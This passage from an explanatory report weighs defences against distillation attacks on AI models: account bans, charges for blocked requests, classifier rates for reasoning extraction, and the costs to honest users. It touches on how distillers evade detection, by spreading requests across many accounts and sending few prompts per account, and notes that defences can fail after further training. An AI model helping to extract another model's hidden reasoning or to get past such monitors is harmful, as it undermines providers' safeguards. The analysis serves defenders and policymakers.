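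Fast bans still force a campaign to use more accounts. At the peak rate reported for Alibaba, an account sends about 70 exchanges in two hours. If every account were banned after two hours, collecting a million exchanges would take about 14,000 accounts. An operator who sent two prompts a day from each account would give the provider much less evidence to act on in that time.

Anthropic also sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. On 24 September, it resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, but only when the safeguard has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

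Suppose a request costs one cent and one extraction attempt in 500 succeeds. Charging for every attempt, instead of only for successful ones, raises the attacker's cost per success from one cent to $5. If an honest customer sends 100,000 requests and the safeguard wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, the blocked requests account for $1 of a $1,000 bill. Unlike the computing puzzles that Dziedzic and colleagues designed, this charge is the same however many accounts the attacker uses.

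A provider loses money when it turns distillers away. Anthropic said that it had given up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, and that doing nothing would have been easier because distillers are paying customers.

### What the reported reductions measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that distillers now collect about 90 to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure more exactly, as a 10- to 100-fold reduction in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. This measure does not cover the ordinary answers that distillers can still collect.

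Anthropic measured this figure itself and can count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure would fall if distillers gave up, but also if some learnt to avoid detection. The company describes the evidence as early.

Cutting a copier's data by 90% may reduce its gains by less than 90%. In Khilar's test with a small model, 1,000 mathematics answers gave almost half the improvement that 10,000 gave. Those were ordinary worked answers, so the proportion may be different for a frontier model's hidden reasoning. Distillers may also switch to less protected models. According to 许, Anthropic urged other companies to build similar defences for this reason.

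OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes the company's layered defences, which OpenAI tested by attacking them. O'Shei reports the main result, that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates come from a fixed test, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's figure, which describes real traffic. At 0.2%, an attacker with unlimited free attempts would still succeed once in 500 tries, so charges and bans matter even when the classifier is good.

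Withholding the exact reasoning may achieve less than these figures suggest. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective immediately after copying fail once the copier trains the model further. It suggests that defences covering whole batches of requests could do better. OpenAI's student models also had some further training, and those with exact reasoning still did better than those with summaries. The results may differ because of the amount or kind of training.

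Anthropic's false-positive rate of less than 0.1% is for the classifier that blocks extraction attempts. It doesn't measure how often the company wrongly bans an account or wrongly links the accounts of unrelated users. Because attackers are rare, honest users can make up a large share of those affected even at this low rate.

### What honest users lose

How much inconvenience is justified depends partly on how much distillation helps the companies that do it. The security agencies call distillation the core of those companies' development. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the main open question. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should answer that question before they impose new restrictions.

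Linkage reduces users' privacy. Anthropic traced DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers by examining data attached to the accounts' requests. The same technique could identify a journalist or a dissident who uses a false name for good reason. The proxy network with 20,000 accounts also carried requests from unrelated customers, so anyone who investigates such a network will examine their records too.

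A provider can defend comparing payment and network data across accounts by saying that it already holds the data for billing and security, and that comparing it is less intrusive than reading conversations. It can also delete the links between accounts once an investigation ends. Sharing indicators with other companies is harder to defend, because one company's mistake could lead several others to block the same person. Companies could reduce that risk by treating a shared indicator as a reason to investigate, not as sufficient grounds for a ban.

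Charging for wrongly blocked requests costs the average customer very little, as in the example, but the errors may not be spread evenly across customers. A developer whose software regularly asks Claude to explain its earlier steps could have far more than 0.1% of requests wrongly blocked, and would pay for all of them. Refunding these charges for customers with an established history would solve much of this problem without making attacks from new accounts cheaper.

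When providers hide a model's reasoning, customers lose information they use. O'Shei argues that customers pay for these tokens and need them to trace what an AI agent did, since the first sign that an agent has gone wrong often appears in its reasoning. Summaries preserve some of this information, but customers can't check what a summary left out.

Evaluators often edit a conversation's history to test how a model reacts to different situations, but Anthropic's rule prevents new accounts from doing so on its newest models. OpenAI's method is less restrictive because users can still edit the history and lose only the hidden reasoning.

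Altered answers could do more damage than blocked ones. Khilar's tests showed that a monitor can mistake a harmless group running a mathematics test for a copying campaign. If a provider secretly gave worse answers to users flagged by mistake, a customer comparing models would record the wrong scores, and a safety researcher might publish them. After a refusal, both would at least know that something was missing. The provider could limit this harm by altering answers only after a human has reviewed the account, or by changing only features that honest customers rarely need.

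Laws could add to these barriers. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, a White House memorandum in April described the campaigns as deliberate and industrial in scale. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, which leaves room for new legislation. The Center for Data Innovation supports a legal framework but warns that a badly designed one could criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking.

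### Verified access and appeals

Under verified access, a provider checks a customer's identity and purpose once and then allows work that would look suspicious from an unknown account. For example, a university group that has described its tests in advance could edit conversation histories or send the same set of borderline requests to every new model. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme already takes a similar approach for cybersecurity.

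After verifying an account, the provider has to keep comparing its activity with its stated purpose, because educational and security research accounts were among the routes that distillers exploited most. An established university can manage the paperwork more easily than an independent researcher such as Khilar, so a fair scheme would also need to accept other evidence, like published work or a reference.

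Appeals help people whom the provider did not verify in advance. A banned customer may ask which requests caused the ban, but a full explanation would teach attackers what the monitor looks for. The provider can instead ask the customer for evidence, such as a contract or a description of their software, and have a person compare it with the account's activity. This evidence provides context from outside the requests, which monitors are worst at assessing.

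The workload of reviewing appeals seems manageable. If a company bans 10,000 accounts a week, 1% of them wrongly, and each honest customer's appeal takes an hour to review, the reviews take 100 hours a week. Appeals from distillers would add to this, though an operator with thousands of false accounts would have to invent a convincing business for each. The share of bans that reviewers overturn would also give the provider an estimate of its error rate, but the estimate would be too low because many wrongly banned customers would go to a competitor instead of appealing.
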